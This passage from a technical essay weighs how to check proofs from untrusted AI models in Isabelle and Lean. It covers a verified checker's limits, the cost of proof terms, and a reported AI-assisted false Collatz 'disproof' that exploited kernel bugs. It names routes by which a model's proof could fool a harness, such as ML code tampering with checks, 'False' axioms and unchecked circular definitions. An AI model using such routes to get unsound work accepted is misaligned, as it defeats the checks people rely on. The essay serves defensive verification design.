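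The checker can handle everything in two of Isabelle's smaller logics, first-order logic (FOL) and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), but only part of HOL. In 2021 it covered about 12% of HOL's main library, or 10,000 lines. In a later journal version, Roßkopf and Nipkow report these results:

| Logic | Lines of theory text | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| FOL | 4,500 | 40 seconds |
| ZF | 55,000 | 12 minutes |
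| HOL | 29,000 | 110 minutes |

Checking took over 90% of the time. HOL took about 17 times as long per line as set theory, mainly because of type classes and because before each theorem the program confirms that the whole background theory is well formed. That step takes longer with every new constant, type and class. At the HOL rate, the 100,000 lines Claude wrote for Traytel would take more than six hours. The actual time would probably be much longer, since those lines build on libraries far larger than the part of HOL in this test.

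The checker rejects any proof that uses an oracle, which rules out `sorry` and `eval`. But it would accept a proof from the axiom `magic: "False"`, because the axiom is part of the theory Θ. It also treats definitions as axioms and does not check them for circularity. The checker runs inside Isabelle, which calls it after each named theorem through 150 lines of unverified connecting code, and ML code in a model's theory could interfere with this process. The checker would have to run in a separate process to guard against an untrusted author, and somebody would still have to review the axioms and definitions.

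The Technical University of Munich's project page, *SW_GruVe*, lists plans to check proofs from the Archive, handle compressed proof terms and rule out circular definitions. There seems to be no published report that the checker now does this. Researchers can also send Isabelle's proof terms to checkers outside the HOL family. Frédéric Blanqui has pointed Isabelle users to `Isabelle_Dedukti`, which exports them to Dedukti and Lambdapi.

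### What proof terms cost

The option `record_proofs` controls how much proof information Isabelle stores, from level 0 to level 2, which keeps full proof terms. In Walther Neuper's copy of an older options file, the default is a negative number, which leaves the level unchanged.

Memory is the main difficulty. In July 2019, *support export_proofs, prune_proofs* (wenzelm, 2019) added an option to export proof terms and another to remove them from memory after the export. That October, Isabelle (2019) gained an option to export proof terms in a standardized form, with the warning "not scalable" in its description.

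Mario Carneiro tried a different approach to large exports, modifying the kernel to keep "proof traces" instead of proof terms, according to a message that Makarius (2020) quotes in *Debugging help*. Creating traces adds almost no overhead, but they refer to old data that Isabelle would otherwise delete, so memory use can still grow. A harness doesn't need to export every attempt and could reserve exports for the few answers that pass the other checks and matter most, such as a claimed proof of an open problem.

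### The Collatz "disproof"

Lean routinely stores proof terms, which a second checker can recheck, but that checker can also accept a false proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which contained no `sorry` and passed both Lean's kernel and a second checker, nanoda. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

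Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof used two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda. Lean's kernel has built-in support for inductive types, such as lists and trees. When one inductive type appears inside the definition of another, the kernel creates an auxiliary type. If a parameter of the original type did not occur in any of its data, the auxiliary type omitted the parameter and the kernel never checked it, so an author could hide an ill-typed expression there. Nanoda did check the parameter, but it failed to verify a type name in another kind of expression, so it wrongly accepted the expression hidden in the proof.

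Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix in Lean, suggested instead that AI models had become good enough to find such bugs, so several people were finding them at about the same time.

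### Are stored proofs worth having?

Paulson concluded that proofs aren't worth storing. He compared it to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a prover's kernel had missed. He also argued that systems with stored proofs tend to put features like inductive types in the kernel, where a bug can make any statement provable, whereas Isabelle and the HOL systems keep these features outside it.

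De Moura concluded that independent checking works, as long as users keep both checkers up to date. The false proof needed a separate bug in each of two programs. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura also reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This weakens Paulson's claim about the lack of examples, although the AI found these bugs and nanoda's results showed only that it did not share them.

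A second checker helps only if it is independent of the first. Lean4lean, Carneiro's project to verify Lean's kernel, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was translated from the official code. The bug also supports Paulson's argument about kernel size, since it was in a feature that his preferred kernels do not contain. But storing proofs doesn't require a large kernel. Isabelle can record proof terms, and its `datatype` command still works outside the kernel.

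Whether to require a stored proof from an untrusted source depends on whether that source can run ML code in Isabelle. A model that writes only proof bodies with permitted commands can't call kernel functions directly, the way the Collatz proof did in Lean, and a small kernel leaves fewer bugs for it to hit by accident. Paulson's view fits this case well. A stored proof would protect the harness only against an unknown bug in Isabelle itself, and would take hours for a large project.

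If the model may write ML, a small kernel gives little protection, because the code can falsify the tests in `Verdict` without touching the kernel. De Moura opposes restricting program code in Lean, arguing that an attacker could still write compiled files or change memory, and that the kernel should therefore check finished proofs in a separate process. Restrictions make more sense in an Isabelle harness that accepts only text and runs it in a container, because that blocks some of those routes. But they fail if the command list has a single gap. An exported proof term avoids this weakness because another program can check it without running the author's code.

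So de Moura is right about what a harness needs when it permits ML, but Isabelle doesn't yet offer it for ordinary HOL developments, because the verified checker is too slow, covers too little, and runs in the wrong process. Until that changes, developers are better off restricting commands wherever the task allows. For the highest assurance, Paulson suggests Candle, which needs no stored proofs. But Candle runs HOL Light proofs, so somebody would first have to translate the Isabelle theory.
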